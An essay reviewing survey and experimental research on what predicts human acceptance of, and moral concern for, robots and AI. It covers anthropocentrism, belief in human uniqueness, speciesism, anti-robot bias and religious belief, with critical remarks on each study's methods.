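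The exclusion could also have distorted the correlations. In earlier Polish research, anthropocentrism correlated at 0.41 with belief that the soul exists, so excluding doubters removes many people with low anthropocentrism scores. Narrowing the range of scores usually weakens a correlation, so the correlation in the whole population could be stronger than −0.27. It could also be weaker if doubters have other reasons for their views about robots.

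The moral status questions are a rough measure. In the published English, one of them is "Is humanoid robot Sophia allowed to cause pain?", which could mean hurting Sophia or Sophia hurting someone else. Another was whether the character could be annihilated without medical or safety considerations. Answers to this question were so inconsistent with the others that the researchers dropped it for the robot and the cyborg, though they kept it for the chimpanzee. Dropping it raised alpha for the robot from 0.54 to 0.78. The remaining six questions mix protection from harm with citizenship and legal rights, and none concerns replacement.

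Participants judged moral status before they rated mind and soul, so some may have denied Sophia a mind to match the judgement they had just made.

Finally, the sample sizes in the robot study are inconsistent. It reports 393 recruits, 108 exclusions and 215 people analysed, but 393 minus 108 is 285. The most likely explanation is that 393 is a misprint for 323, which would leave exactly 215 people and match the reported exclusion rate of 33.4%. In that case, the error would not affect the correlations.

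### Anthropocentrism and dislike of robots

Fortuna and colleagues used the same four statements in an online survey of 364 Polish speakers, but did not exclude people who doubted that the soul exists. They asked about robots in general rather than one character. Anthropocentrism correlated at 0.22 with negative attitudes to robots that have human traits, such as emotions, and at 0.29 with negative attitudes to interacting with robots. These correlations are about as strong as the one for Sophia, which is some evidence that the exclusions did not cause that earlier result.

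Part of the relationship involved fear of AI. Anthropocentric people were somewhat more worried that AI would take jobs or get out of control, and somewhat more likely to find humanoid machines frightening. Both fears were associated with disliking robots. For attitudes to humanlike robots, the indirect paths add up to about 0.07 and the direct path is 0.15, so roughly a third of the relationship involves these fears.

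Fortuna and colleagues conclude that anthropocentrism makes people especially sensitive to technology that threatens humanity's position. They point out that anxiety about learning to use AI, which has little to do with human status, did not explain the link. But in the analysis of attitudes to humanlike robots, anthropocentrism was equally related to all three kinds of anxiety (β = 0.16), including anxiety about learning to use AI. The three kinds differed in how closely they were related to disliking robots. The results fit a general unease about new technology at least as well as a specific concern for humanity's rank.

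### Belief that robots can never be like humans

*Development of the Beliefs in Human Nature Uniqueness Scale* (Giger, Piçarra and colleagues, 2024) measured a different belief. Participants imagined an "ultrasophisticated" robot and rated how much they agreed that it will never feel the same emotions as a human, use language in the same way, or have consciousness or morality, and that it will always be a mechanical imitation. In seven studies with 1,044 Portuguese participants, people tended to agree, with average scores between 5.0 and 5.5 out of 7.

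This belief predicts attitudes to robots much better than anthropocentrism does. Giger and colleagues used a Portuguese version of an attitude questionnaire with 187 people, and found that the belief correlated at −0.50 with favourable attitudes to robots with human traits. Fortuna and colleagues used the questionnaire in Polish, and the equivalent correlation with anthropocentrism was only 0.22 in size. The belief therefore accounted for 25% of the variance in attitudes, compared with 5% for anthropocentrism.

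The Portuguese scale has an advantage in this comparison because its statements are about robots. People who think a robot could never have real emotions will naturally be less keen on one that seems to have them. The Polish statements don't mention machines, so any relationship with attitudes to robots has to come from a broader view of humans.

The smaller studies showed signs of the same pattern. After watching a video of a realistic android, people who believed more strongly in human uniqueness reported more fear, disgust and similar feelings (r = 0.49). For an obviously mechanical robot, the relationship was weak and not significant, though each group had only 30 people. In a study of 63 people, those who scored higher on this belief thought that developing robots with human features was less useful, less ethical and more dangerous.

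That last result is odd if the scale measures a prediction. Someone who is sure that robots will never have emotions or morality has little reason to fear efforts to give them these qualities. Some respondents who agree that a robot will "never" be conscious may mean that it shouldn't be, or that they would refuse to recognise it if it were. Others may think that a convincing imitation of a conscious being is dangerous because it isn't conscious.

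Among 100 people, those who said they more often try to see things from another person's perspective were more likely to deny human qualities to robots (r = 0.31), so a high score also doesn't seem to come from a lack of interest in other points of view. Giger and colleagues suggest that people understand other minds by starting from their own, and that this works badly for robots.

*Intention to Work with Social Robots* (Giger, Piçarra and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 117 people, most of them Brazilian, found an equally strong correlation between belief in human uniqueness and attitudes to humanlike robots (r = −0.54). Participants were also asked whether they would want to work with a robot they had just seen in a video. Belief in human uniqueness was only indirectly related to their willingness. People who held the belief more strongly liked humanlike robots less, and people who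 liked them less felt less able to work with one. Both the dislike and the lower confidence were associated with being less willing to work with the robot. Even this indirect link concerns accepting a robot as a colleague, which is a far smaller step than accepting one as a successor.

The scale would also misclassify some of the people who matter most to this question. Someone who shares Faggella's hope for conscious successors but thinks machines can never be conscious would score high, like a firm believer in human exceptionalism. A Christian who thinks robots might one day be conscious, but that God cares especially about humans, would score low.

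### Whether one's own life matters to the universe

Cosmic mattering is a person's sense that their life is significant in the universe as a whole. *More Than a Momentary Blip in the Universe* (Prinzing, Van Cappellen and Fredrickson, 2021) examines why religious people tend to find their lives more meaningful. Psychologists had usually pointed to the communities that religions create. In *New psychology study provides insight into why religion boosts meaning in life* (Dolan, 2022), Prinzing said he thought believers would explain it differently, as they tend to say that without God, "we would be just a cosmic accident".

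To compare the two explanations, the researchers had people rate statements such as "My life matters in the grand scheme of the universe" and "My life matters to other people". Cosmic mattering accounted for the whole link between religiousness and meaning in life. Mattering to other people accounted for only part of it, about a quarter in two of the earlier studies. Only the last two of the five studies, with 301 and 654 participants, measured cosmic mattering. As Prinzing acknowledged to Dolan, they were not experiments, and nearly all the religious participants were Christians, Jews or Muslims.

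These statements are about "my life", whereas the Polish scale is about humans. According to Kahane, one person's significance can be very different from humanity's, and people can care about cosmic significance without thinking of themselves at all. But the believers Prinzing describes move easily from what "we" would be without God to whether anything they do matters, so among religious people, beliefs about their own significance and humanity's may well go together. None of these studies reports how closely the two are related.

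Many people may not have a settled view on their cosmic significance. Prinzing and Fredrickson (2021), in *What does it mean to matter*, asked participants to say whether their lives mattered and explain their answers. Most wrote about their effect on other people, and very few mentioned the grand scheme of things. Yet when the researchers asked about it directly, cosmic mattering predicted well-being better than mattering to others did. People evidently have feelings about the question once someone raises it, but some may first consider it when they take a survey.

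Only one of these studies relates cosmic mattering to something resembling an AI successor. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023), 1,007 people read a story about a scientist who uploads his mind. Tiny robots replace his brain cells one by one and copy his brain onto a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up in the computer. Participants then judged whether he had acted morally.

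People with a stronger sense that their lives matter approved less of AI successors (r = −0.19). One of the statements they rated was "Even considering how big the universe is, I can say that my life matters". Having a purpose in life and feeling that life makes sense were very weakly related to lower approval, and neither predicted approval once the researchers controlled for mattering.

Religion does not seem to explain all of this. People who believed in an afterlife approved of the upload least, averaging 3.9 out of 7, compared with 4.6 among those who were sure there was none. But in both groups, each extra point of mattering went with lower approval, by about 0.20 points among believers and 0.18 among people who rejected an afterlife, although the second estimate is uncertain and could be close to zero. About two thirds of the sample were atheists or agnostics, so this study covers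 many of the people the Polish researchers left out.

The analysis was exploratory, and the correlation accounts for less than 4% of the differences in approval. Laakasuo and colleagues also offer an explanation unrelated to humanity's place in the universe. People who already feel that their lives matter, perhaps because they expect to leave a legacy, may be less interested in the kind of immortality that uploading would offer. The scientist in the story also uploads only himself, so a reader could think he threw away a valuable human life and still not object to a future in which uploaded minds outnumber everyone else.

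## Speciesism and bias against non-biological minds

When Larry Page called Elon Musk a speciesist, he assumed that favouring humans over machines is much like favouring humans over animals. If he was right, both attitudes would come from the same bias, so people who care little about animals should also care little about AI. Researchers could then use what they know about attitudes to animals to predict who will reject AI successors.

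### The case for a single bias

People who are prejudiced against one social group tend to be prejudiced against others, even when the groups have little in common. Jaeger (2023), in *Prejudice Across Species Lines*, reviews evidence that the pattern extends to animals. The usual explanation is social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to dominate others. Someone who ranks human groups this way may also rank humans above animals, and could easily rank machines lowest.

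To test this, researchers need a measure of speciesism that does not just record what people believe about animals' abilities. Caviola and colleagues developed the speciesism scale by narrowing 27 statements to six. They avoided statements such as "A pig has a lower capacity to suffer than a dog", because someone could agree without thinking that species matters. The final six include "Morally, animals always count for less than humans" and a claim that humans may use animals however they want. When 333 people completed the scale twice, four weeks apart, their scores correlated at 0.88, so speciesism seems to be a lasting attitude.

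Among 242 Americans, speciesism correlated with social dominance orientation (0.42), sexism (0.41), racism (0.32) and homophobia (0.17). When the researchers controlled for social dominance orientation, the correlation fell to 0.01 for racism and 0.04 for homophobia, but only to 0.20 for sexism. We would expect roughly this pattern if a preference for hierarchy underlay most of these attitudes.

Jaeger found a similar pattern among 56,759 people in 46 European countries. People who would not want a neighbour of another race agreed more strongly that "Humans were meant to rule over nature". This statement is closer to a belief in cosmic significance than any item on the speciesism scale, because "meant to" implies that humans were given a role. The difference was small (β = 0.113), but it remained after Jaeger controlled for age, sex, education, income and religiosity. Dolan (2025), in *People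 with dark personality traits show less concern for animal rights*, describes newer research linking belief in human dominance over animals to psychopathy, sadism and low empathy.

The same bias could apply to AI. People who judge beings by the group they belong to, rather than by what they can think or feel, have no reason to judge machines differently. People also tend to deny that the animals they eat have much of a mind, and they might do the same to robots whose work they want.

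But one of Caviola and colleagues' experiments does not fit this account very well. They asked 99 students at a British university to spend time helping either a group that seeks legal rights for chimpanzees or a charity for homeless people. As expected, the students who chose the chimpanzees scored lower on speciesism. But they also scored lower on empathic concern and higher on social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchy between groups (2.72 against 2.14 out of 7). The sample was small, but the result may be relevant because a question about AI successors also makes people choose between humans and someone else.

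### Why people put humans first

Caviola and colleagues tested whether people favour humans only because they think humans are cleverer or suffer more. They asked 140 Americans to divide 100 points between two charities, with real donations to follow. On average, participants gave 72 points to help people with severe mental disabilities and 28 to help chimpanzees, even though they rated the chimpanzees as more intelligent. Scores on the speciesism scale predicted how participants divided the points, even after the researchers controlled for beliefs about intelligence and suffering.

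The scale also predicted how much more people gave to dogs than to pigs, a choice that involves no humans. So it seems to measure a general willingness to rank species, as well as a preference for our own.

In *Humans first*, Caviola and colleagues asked 253 people to imagine that scientists had enhanced some chimpanzees to human or superhuman levels of ability, and that only one of two patients, a human or a chimpanzee, could have a life-saving medicine. When the two were equally capable, 70% chose to save the human. When the chimpanzee was more capable, 53% still chose the human, 29% chose the chimpanzee, and the rest thought either choice equally right. If people feel the same way about machines, greater intelligence would persuade a sizeable minority, but not most people, to favor a machine over a human.

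The researchers also tested whether people think humans are worth more in an absolute sense or only that everyone should favour their own kind. They told 394 people about a rescuer who could give food either to trapped humans or to trapped chimpanzees of similar ability. Of these participants, 79% said a human rescuer should feed the humans, and 60% said a chimpanzee rescuer should feed the chimpanzees. The two figures would be about the same if people believed only in loyalty to one's own kind, and the second would be close to zero if they thought everyone should put humans first. Most people seem to believe in loyalty, and some also think humans matter more.

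In another experiment, participants judged whether an intelligent alien should save a human or another alien. Only about 14% chose the human, while 40% said the alien should save its own kind and 46% said it should flip a coin. The 14% come closest to believing that humans have a special standing in the universe. The researchers had expected religious people to be more likely to think this way, but religiosity did not predict the answers. The results fit Williams's view that people can put humans first out of loyalty alone.

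The results for aliens are also hard to explain with a single bias. If people simply favour humans, they should treat equally capable non-humans alike. In one experiment, 85% put humans ahead of monkeys, but only 55% to 60% put humans ahead of aliens. In another, 57% were willing to harm a monkey to save a human, but only 35% were willing to harm an alien, although participants thought typical monkeys and aliens had similar mental abilities.

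Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may have a specific bias against animals, on top of their preference for humans. They consider this tentative, partly because a highly intelligent monkey may be harder to imagine than a highly intelligent alien. If they are right, the speciesism scale partly measures a bias that doesn't apply to AI, though people may have a separate bias against machines.

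### Robots that pass for people

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, looked for such a bias in six experiments. In most, the researchers showed participants a picture of a real person but told some participants that it showed an advanced robot. Because the picture was the same, any difference in the answers came from the label. The ratings below run from 0 to 10, or from 0 to 100 in the last experiment.

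| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204 | The same photos, labelled human or robot | Comfort: human 7.0, robot 5.7 |
| 2 | 301 | A pharmacy worker, labelled human or robot | Comfort: human 9.1, robot 5.4 |
| 3 | 201 | A shop worker, labelled human or robot | Service rating: human 6.8, robot 5.3 |
| 4 | 200 | Videos arguing that robots can or cannot be conscious | Comfort in a shop with robot staff: can 5.1, cannot 3.9 |
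| 5 | 610 | An employee, labelled human or robot | Service rating: human 6.4, robot 5.7 |
| 6 | 519 | Humanlike robots, with or without deadly work in mines | Moral concern: without 51, with 35 |

The gap between human and robot ranged from 0.3 standard deviations in the fifth experiment to 1.5 in the second. The researchers preregistered only the last two experiments.

De Freitas and colleagues argue that people rate robots lower because they are not biological. In the pharmacy experiment, participants rated the human 8.6 out of 10 for having consciousness and a soul, and the identical-looking robot 1.7. In the third experiment, people who saw the worker as less of a living organism also credited it with less consciousness, soul and empathy, and people who credited it with less of these qualities expected worse service.

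This may not be prejudice. In the third experiment, the researchers told participants that the robots would look, move and talk exactly like people, but did not say that the robots would feel anything. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish people who reasonably doubt that behaviour proves consciousness from prejudiced people who would dismiss a robot even if it were conscious.

The fourth experiment suggests that beliefs about robot consciousness affect people's acceptance of robots. Participants watched a video of a professor arguing either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not. Those who heard the argument for robot consciousness were more comfortable with robot staff and more interested in a robot companion, even though they also felt more strongly that robots blur the line between humans and machines. The robots were equally non-biological in both groups,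 so people's objections cannot be based on biology alone. Because every participant saw one of the two videos, the results do not show whether the first made people more comfortable or the second made them less so.

The sixth experiment provides better evidence of bias. Participants who learned that the robots would work in radioactive mines until the radiation destroyed them rated the robots as less able to understand harm (40 out of 100, compared with 47 in the control group) and felt less moral concern for them. Robots that wore out with age scored about the same as those in the control group, so the mention of death did not cause the difference. People seem to have played down the robots' minds once they knew about the dangerous work, much as they do with animals they eat.

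But beliefs about whether the robots could understand harm accounted for only 4.2 points of the 15.8-point fall in moral concern relative to the control group. Participants may also have assumed that a robot built for such a mine was equipment that its owners were entitled to use up.

For the fifth experiment, De Freitas and colleagues adapted the speciesism scale by replacing "animals" with "robots", and participants completed it two days before the main survey. The 65% who scored above 4.4 rated the robot employee's service 1.27 points lower than the human's. Among the rest, there was no reliable difference. This shows that some people are consistently less favourable towards robots, but participants never completed the animal version, so we don't know whether the same people are less favourable towards animals. Also, four of the six experiments, including this one, were mainly about robots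 as service staff, and a customer could prefer a human without thinking that robots lack moral status.

### What predicts moral concern for AI

Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, asked about moral concern directly. They recruited 300 US adults online and analysed responses from the 283 who passed an attention check. The group was fairly young (average age 34) and politically liberal. Participants read that "robots/AI" included robots, computer programs and virtual copies of human brains.

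The researchers measured substratism with six statements about artificial beings. They also measured two traits that earlier research had mostly ignored: how strongly people identified as science-fiction fans, and techno-animism, the belief that technology has something like a spirit or life force. Participants high in techno-animism agreed, for example, that the boundaries between humanity, nature and technology are vague.

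The table shows standardised coefficients (β) for three of the outcomes. Perceived mind is how much people expect future AIs to think and have feelings. The moral circle measures concern for 12 kinds of being, from family members to robots. Moral exclusion is how much people deny that fairness applies to artificial beings, so a positive coefficient means less concern for AI. Numbers in brackets are not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

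| Predictor | Perceived mind of future AI | Wider moral circle | Moral exclusion of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substratism | −0.30 | (−0.18) | 0.48 |
| Science-fiction fan identity | 0.30 | (0.07) | −0.36 |
| Techno-animism | 0.28 | (0.02) | −0.38 |
| Human-centred social norms | (−0.03) | (−0.09) | 0.15 |
| Social dominance orientation | (−0.10) | (−0.02) | (0.02) |
| Not being religious | (0.02) | (−0.09) | (−0.03) |
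| Diet that restricts animal products | (0.08) | (0.07) | (−0.04) |
| Variance explained by the full model | 44% | 17% | 70% |

Participants rated the minds of future AIs at 55 out of 100 on average, compared with 36 for the AIs that existed in 2021. Each extra point of substratism on a seven-point scale predicted a rating about 5 points lower for future AIs. Science-fiction fans gave higher ratings, and being a fan was about as strong a predictor as substratism. Fans may have spent years imagining machines with feelings, or people who already find such machines plausible may be drawn to science fiction.

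Pauketat and Anthis added the predictors in stages, starting with demographics and ending with emotions towards AI. Each coefficient comes from the stage at which the predictor first entered, so it adjusts for earlier predictors but not later ones. Religion, for instance, made almost no difference even though it entered before any of the attitudes, alongside age, income and diet. With 30 predictors, the full model would explain some variance by chance alone. Adjusting for this reduces the variance explained from 44% to 37%.

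These results are weak evidence that a human-centred worldview has little to do with whether people expect AIs to have minds, because the survey did not measure that worldview very well. The questions about human-centred norms asked what "most people who are important to me" think or do, such as whether they eat meat. Someone with mostly vegan friends might still believe strongly in human superiority. Answers to the four questions were also not very consistent with each other (Cronbach's alpha = 0.55). The Polish researchers asked people about their own anthropocentric beliefs and did find a modest relationship between those beliefs and how much mind people saw in the robot Sophia.

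### The problem of circularity

Substratism may predict attitudes to AI so well because the two are nearly the same. One of the six statements is "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans". The outcomes included questions about whether artificial beings' feelings are worth the same as human feelings, which anyone who agrees with that statement has more or less answered already.

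The size of the coefficients fits this objection. Substratism is most closely related to moral exclusion (0.48), which was measured with statements such as "considerations of fairness apply to artificial beings too". Its relationship with perceived mind, which is a different question, is weaker (−0.30). Its relationship with the moral circle is the weakest (−0.18). Ten of the 12 entities in that measure were humans, animals, an apple tree and a coral reef. The other two were robots and AIs, so even this weak relationship may come partly from where participants placed those two. It was also not statistically significant after correction (p = 0.145), so there is little evidence that people high in substratism have a narrower moral circle in general.

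The result for perceived mind is the hardest to dismiss as circular, because a person could expect future AIs to have feelings and still think those feelings matter less than human ones. But beliefs about AI minds could influence substratism scores, rather than the reverse. Someone who is sure that machines will never feel anything has a good reason to say they count for less, whatever they are made of, and would score high on substratism without being prejudiced against silicon. To separate the two explanations, researchers could tell participants that an AI feels pain exactly as a human does, then ask whether its pain matters as much.

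The speciesism scale has a similar weakness, since one of its statements is almost identical, with "animals" in place of "artificial beings". But Caviola and colleagues reduced the problem by using the scale to predict how people divided donations and by controlling for people's beliefs about animals' minds.

### Whether concern for animals extends to AI

Pauketat and Anthis did not use the speciesism scale, but they collected some evidence about concern for animals and for AI in the same people. Participants could donate any part of a $2 bonus to one of five organisations. They gave 29 cents on average, and most of the donations went to two animal charities, Mercy For Animals and the World Wildlife Fund. People who restricted animal products in their diet gave more, but they did not expect significantly more mind in future AIs or exclude AIs any less (see table). Some of them may have chosen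 their diet for health or religious reasons, which would make a link harder to detect.

People who donated more also tended to exclude AI slightly less (r = −0.15) and to show slightly more support for policies that protect it (r = 0.13). Pauketat and Anthis suggest that concern may spread from animals to AI, or from AI to animals. If so, the effect is small, because each correlation accounts for only about 2% of the variance.

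The way people drew their moral circles also counts against a single bias. In a factor analysis, which finds groups of answers that rise and fall together, concern for chimpanzees and chickens fell into the same group as concern for neighbours, refugees and charity workers. Concern for robots and AIs fell into another group, with concern for apple trees, and was also related to support for AI rights. So people who felt more concern for chimpanzees were mainly those who felt more concern for other humans. The two groups were not fully separate, because concern for chimpanzees and chickens was also weakly related to the group that contained robots.

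Social dominance orientation, the supposed root of both biases, correlated at 0.42 with speciesism but only 0.16 with substratism, so it accounts for about 18% of the variance in speciesism and less than 3% in substratism. Part of the gap may come from the sample, since most of Pauketat and Anthis's participants scored near the bottom of the social dominance scale, and a narrow range of scores weakens correlations. Even so, the correlation with substratism would probably be much stronger if a preference for hierarchy were the main reason people disregard both animals and AI.

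Concern for animals and concern for AI may still work in similar ways. *Extending perspective taking to nonhuman animals and AI* describes two parallel experiments in which people tried to take the perspective of either a farmed pig or an artificial entity. The exercise did not change their moral attitudes overall in either experiment, but it had an indirect effect in both, improving attitudes to the extent that people felt more empathy or connection with the pig or the AI. This similarity in how attitudes change does not show that people who care about pigs also care about AIs.

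We might also expect a weak relationship even among people with no bias. Many people oppose speciesism because they think what matters is whether a being can suffer. If they believe that pigs suffer and computers do not, they can consistently care about pigs and not about computers. They would score low on speciesism and still object to AI successors that felt nothing.

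## Religious belief

Religion gives some people a reason to rank humans above machines regardless of what machines can think or feel, so one would expect devout people to be the least willing to accept AI. Surveys in several countries do find more fear and dislike of AI among religious people, but the relationship is weak, and some studies find the opposite.

### God's image, the soul and playing God

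In Genesis, God makes humans in his own image and gives them dominion over other creatures. The Qur'an calls them God's vice-regents. *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots* (Ikari, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes this idea as the foundation of the Western belief that humans are superior to other beings. The Adventist Church's *God, Humanity and AI* goes further, with the question "If we reject imago Dei [the image of God], why prioritise humans at all?" Williams would have answered that loyalty to other humans is reason enough. The Adventist article also objects to transhumanism, because trying to overcome weakness and death without submitting to God can be blasphemous. A believer who accepts both arguments would reject enhanced humans as successors, as well as AIs that were never human.

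Another argument is that thinking and feeling require a soul, which only God can give. Alan Turing replied to this objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He argued that it limits God's power, since an omnipotent God could give a soul to a machine if he saw fit. He added that engineers who built a suitable machine would be no more guilty of usurping God's power than parents are when they have children. A believer can accept this reply and still doubt that God has given a soul to any machine, but that doubt is about what God has chosen to do, and a believer could change their mind about that.

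Some people morally object to building AI because they think it interferes in matters that belong to God or nature. Psychologists call this an aversion to playing God. The objection is to the engineers' behavior rather than the machine's worth, so someone could condemn a company for creating a conscious AI and still think it wrong to torture the AI. Similarly, opponents of human cloning need not think that a cloned child would matter less than other children.

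These arguments come mostly from Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Shinto, the traditional religion of Japan, treats humans as part of nature rather than its governors. Many scholars also consider it animistic, meaning that it holds everything to be alive or to have a soul. Animists see no sharp line between people and objects for a robot to cross. Western theologians have developed arguments to help people who feel that humanlike robots make humans seem like mere machines. Ikari and colleagues know of no Japanese scholar who has recognised this as a threat. If they are right about this difference, religion could lower acceptance of AI in one country and raise it in another.

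### Fear and unease among believers

*God or the Machine?* (2026) reports two surveys that support the first possibility. In a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, those who were more religious were also more anxious about AI. In a second survey, of 411 religious Americans, the more religious respondents saw AI as a greater threat.

The American survey also measured three possible reasons for the relationship: moral progressivism, belief that God created humans in his image, and aversion to playing God. The researchers conclude that social identity and moral attitudes toward interfering with nature may help explain it. Those moral attitudes are very close to aversion to playing God, so that aversion has the clearest support of the three. Social identity probably refers to moral progressivism, since people's moral views often reflect the groups they belong to. The conclusion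 does not single out the belief about God's image, although that is the closest of the three to a belief in humanity's cosmic significance. Everyone in the sample was religious, so most of them may have held this belief. If nearly all of them did, it cannot explain why some were more worried than others.

*Religiosity and Attitudes towards Robots* (Webster and Ivanov, 2024), a larger international survey of 1,263 people, found a similar pattern. It grouped respondents by how religious they were, and the more religious groups had less positive attitudes to robots, as the researchers had expected. But religiosity was not a particularly strong influence, and other attitudes were more closely related to how people saw robots. The survey was mainly about robots in service industries, where customers' objections may have little to do with religion.

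If religious people dislike AI because it threatens humanity's special place, they should be especially uneasy about a machine with a mind. *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities* (Grundke, Appel and Stein, 2024) tested this in two experiments, with 391 people in Germany and 617 in the United States. Participants read about a robot called Ellix. In one version, Ellix was a tool that followed instructions. In the other, it could plan, remember and make moral judgements, and its developers were making it truly able to feel hunger, fear and pain. Participants then rated how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt, from 1 to 7.

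The version with a mind disturbed people more in both countries, with the average rating rising from 1.9 to 3.4 in Germany and from 2.4 to 3.8 in the United States. The researchers measured religiosity with statements such as "God has given humanity a complete, unfailing guide to happiness and salvation". In Germany, people one standard deviation more religious than average found Ellix 0.28 points eerier, whichever version they read about. In the United States the difference was only 0.06 points, which could easily be chance.

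Religious people did not react more strongly than others to the robot's mind in either country. Each additional standard deviation of religiosity changed the effect of the mind by 0.06 points in Germany and −0.09 in the United States. The margin of error was about 0.3 points either way, which rules out a large effect but not a modest one. For comparison, people one standard deviation more negative about robots in general found Ellix 0.7 points eerier in Germany and a full point eerier in the United States.

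This is evidence against the idea that believers see thinking machines as rivals, but it has two weaknesses. There were few strong believers, with average religiosity scores of only 2.0 out of 7 in Germany and 2.9 in the United States. Also, believers who are sure that only God can create a mind may not have believed the description of Ellix. They might be no more disturbed by the second robot than by the first because they see both as just machines.

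AI may also affect religion. In an experiment described in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, 1,400 people read about three advances either in AI or in other areas of science. Those who read about AI reported weaker religious conviction afterwards. The experiment was designed to detect a temporary effect, but if years of contact with AI have a similar one, people who are used to the technology will tend to be less religious. Religious people would then appear warier of AI in surveys, even if their beliefs about humanity had no effect on their attitude to it.

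### Moral concern for robots in the United States and Japan

Ikari and colleagues provide the best test of whether the effect of religion depends on the tradition. They surveyed 1,802 people in the United States and 1,979 in Japan. Participants looked at pictures of three humanoid robots, then judged 13 situations in which someone mistreats a robot, such as repeatedly firing a pellet gun at one in the woods or telling one that it is too ugly to stand at an entrance. The more unacceptable participants found such behaviour, the higher they scored on what the researchers call moral care.

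The researchers measured religiosity by belief in God, spirits, souls, an afterlife and miracles, and by how often people visited a church, temple or shrine. They also measured anthropocentrism and animism, two values that they associate with religion. The anthropocentrism scale has 11 statements, including "Man is the most significant entity in the universe" and the claim that any life found elsewhere in the universe will probably prove inferior to human life. Such statements make the scale a better measure of belief in cosmic significance than the four Polish statements, only one of which mentions the universe. To measure animism, they asked, for example, whether a handmade object acquires part of its maker's soul and whether the ocean has consciousness.

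The table gives standardised coefficients (β) for moral care. The researchers tested religiosity and values in separate models, each controlling for empathy, age, gender, education and experience with robots. Numbers in brackets are not statistically significant.

| Predictor of moral care for robots | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Religious beliefs | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| Religious attendance | (−0.02) | (−0.02) |
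| Anthropocentrism | −0.22 | −0.06 |
| Animism | −0.07 | 0.19 |
| Variance explained by the religiosity model | 25% | 14% |
| Variance explained by the values model | 29% | 17% |

Americans with stronger religious beliefs cared slightly less about the mistreatment of robots, while Japanese people with stronger beliefs cared slightly more. Both relationships were tiny, but they differed reliably from each other. Going to a place of worship made no difference in either country, perhaps because many people in Japan visit shrines as sightseers or to pray for their families.

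Anthropocentrism was a stronger predictor than religious belief in the United States, and animism was a stronger predictor in Japan. Across both countries together, the model with values explained 22% of the variance, compared with 18% for the model with religiosity. Most of the explained variance in both models comes from the control variables, especially empathy, so the gap is smaller than it looks. But when the researchers put religiosity and values into the same model, religious belief no longer predicted anything, while anthropocentrism and animism still did.

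An additional analysis suggests why religion points in opposite directions. In the United States, β from religious belief to anthropocentrism was 0.21, and β from anthropocentrism to moral care was −0.29. In Japan, religious belief was much more closely related to animism (0.56), which in turn went with more moral care (0.20). Multiplying along each path gives

United States: 0.21 × (−0.29) ≈ −0.06

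Japan: 0.56 × 0.20 ≈ 0.11

On this account, American believers care less about robots because their religion encourages them to rank humans first, and Japanese believers care more because theirs encourages them to see life in objects. A single survey cannot confirm that the causes run in this order. Ikari and colleagues had no hypothesis about how religiosity and these values affect each other, and they offer the analysis only as a starting point for future research.

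Before any controls, the correlation between anthropocentrism and moral care was −0.35 in the United States, stronger than the Polish researchers found for the robot Sophia. In Japan it was only −0.04. The belief that humans are the most significant beings in the universe therefore helps predict how Americans will judge the mistreatment of a robot, but barely does so for Japanese people. Perhaps people in Japan can rank humans first without concluding that nothing else deserves moral care.

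The researchers also say that anthropocentrism was the main driver of the difference between the two countries, but their own figures do not support this. Japanese participants scored 0.52 standard deviations higher on moral care. Americans scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on anthropocentrism, and if each of those lowered moral care by 0.22, as it did among Americans, the result would be a gap of

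0.34 × 0.22 ≈ 0.07

That is about a seventh of the difference. Animism explains no more of it, because the average score was almost the same in the two countries. This counts against the popular theory that the Japanese are kind to robots because they are more animistic. The theory may still be right, since the researchers left out the part of the animism questionnaire about divinity in nature, which they thought was too closely tied to Shinto. Japanese participants might have scored higher on that part.

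It is also unclear how far the study compares religions. Three quarters of the Japanese participants said they were not religious, 19% were Buddhist and only 2% gave Shinto as their religion. The researchers assume that Shinto and Buddhism have shaped Japanese culture so thoroughly that they influence people who do not identify with them. That is plausible, but Japan and the United States differ in many other ways, including how films and comics portray robots and how governments promote them. Comparing Buddhists and Christians within one country would separate religion from nationality much better.

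Animism had a small negative effect in the United States, which the researchers did not predict. They suggest that people used to a sharp division between humans and machines may find a robot disturbing when it seems alive. If so, teaching Americans to see more life in machines would not necessarily make them kinder to machines.

### Believers who ask AI for advice

Religious Americans are more likely than others to ask AI about right and wrong. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 695 Americans in two studies about how often they prayed, attended services and sought moral advice from a chatbot. The correlation between religious practice and seeking moral advice from a chatbot was 0.31 in the first study and 0.33 in the second, and it remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, income, social status and politics.

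Church leaders have been much less enthusiastic. Pope Leo has warned against treating AI as an oracle. Catholic.com launched an AI "priest" but, after complaints, removed its clerical title within two days.

Zheng and colleagues found that religious people ask chatbots for moral advice mainly because they seek advice more often in general. The researchers measured this habit by recording how often participants consulted 13 other sources, none of them religious or AI. In the first study, the habit accounted for 0.22 of the 0.31 association, and belief in AI's moral authority accounted for 0.07. In the second study, the two factors accounted for 0.15 and 0.08, leaving about 0.10 unexplained. Religious people were also somewhat more likely to see chatbots as humanlike, but this did not help explain why they asked chatbots for advice once the researchers took the other two factors into account.

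Some of the relationship may come from the way people fill in questionnaires. Participants used the same scale, from "never" to "once a day or more", to report how often they prayed, asked other people for advice and asked AI for advice. People who tend to choose high numbers would make all three look related. When participants rated how religious they were, on a different scale, the correlations with asking AI for advice were lower, at 0.21 and 0.27, but still positive, so this tendency cannot be the whole explanation.

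Experiments suggest that religion can also make people more open to AI by lowering their opinion of humans. In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, Karataş and Cutright (2023) prompted some participants to think about God. Participants then received recommendations from people or from AI on choices ranging from food and entertainment to investments and dental treatment. Those who had thought about God relied less on human advice and were more willing to consider advice from AI. The researchers propose that this happens because thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans make mistakes.

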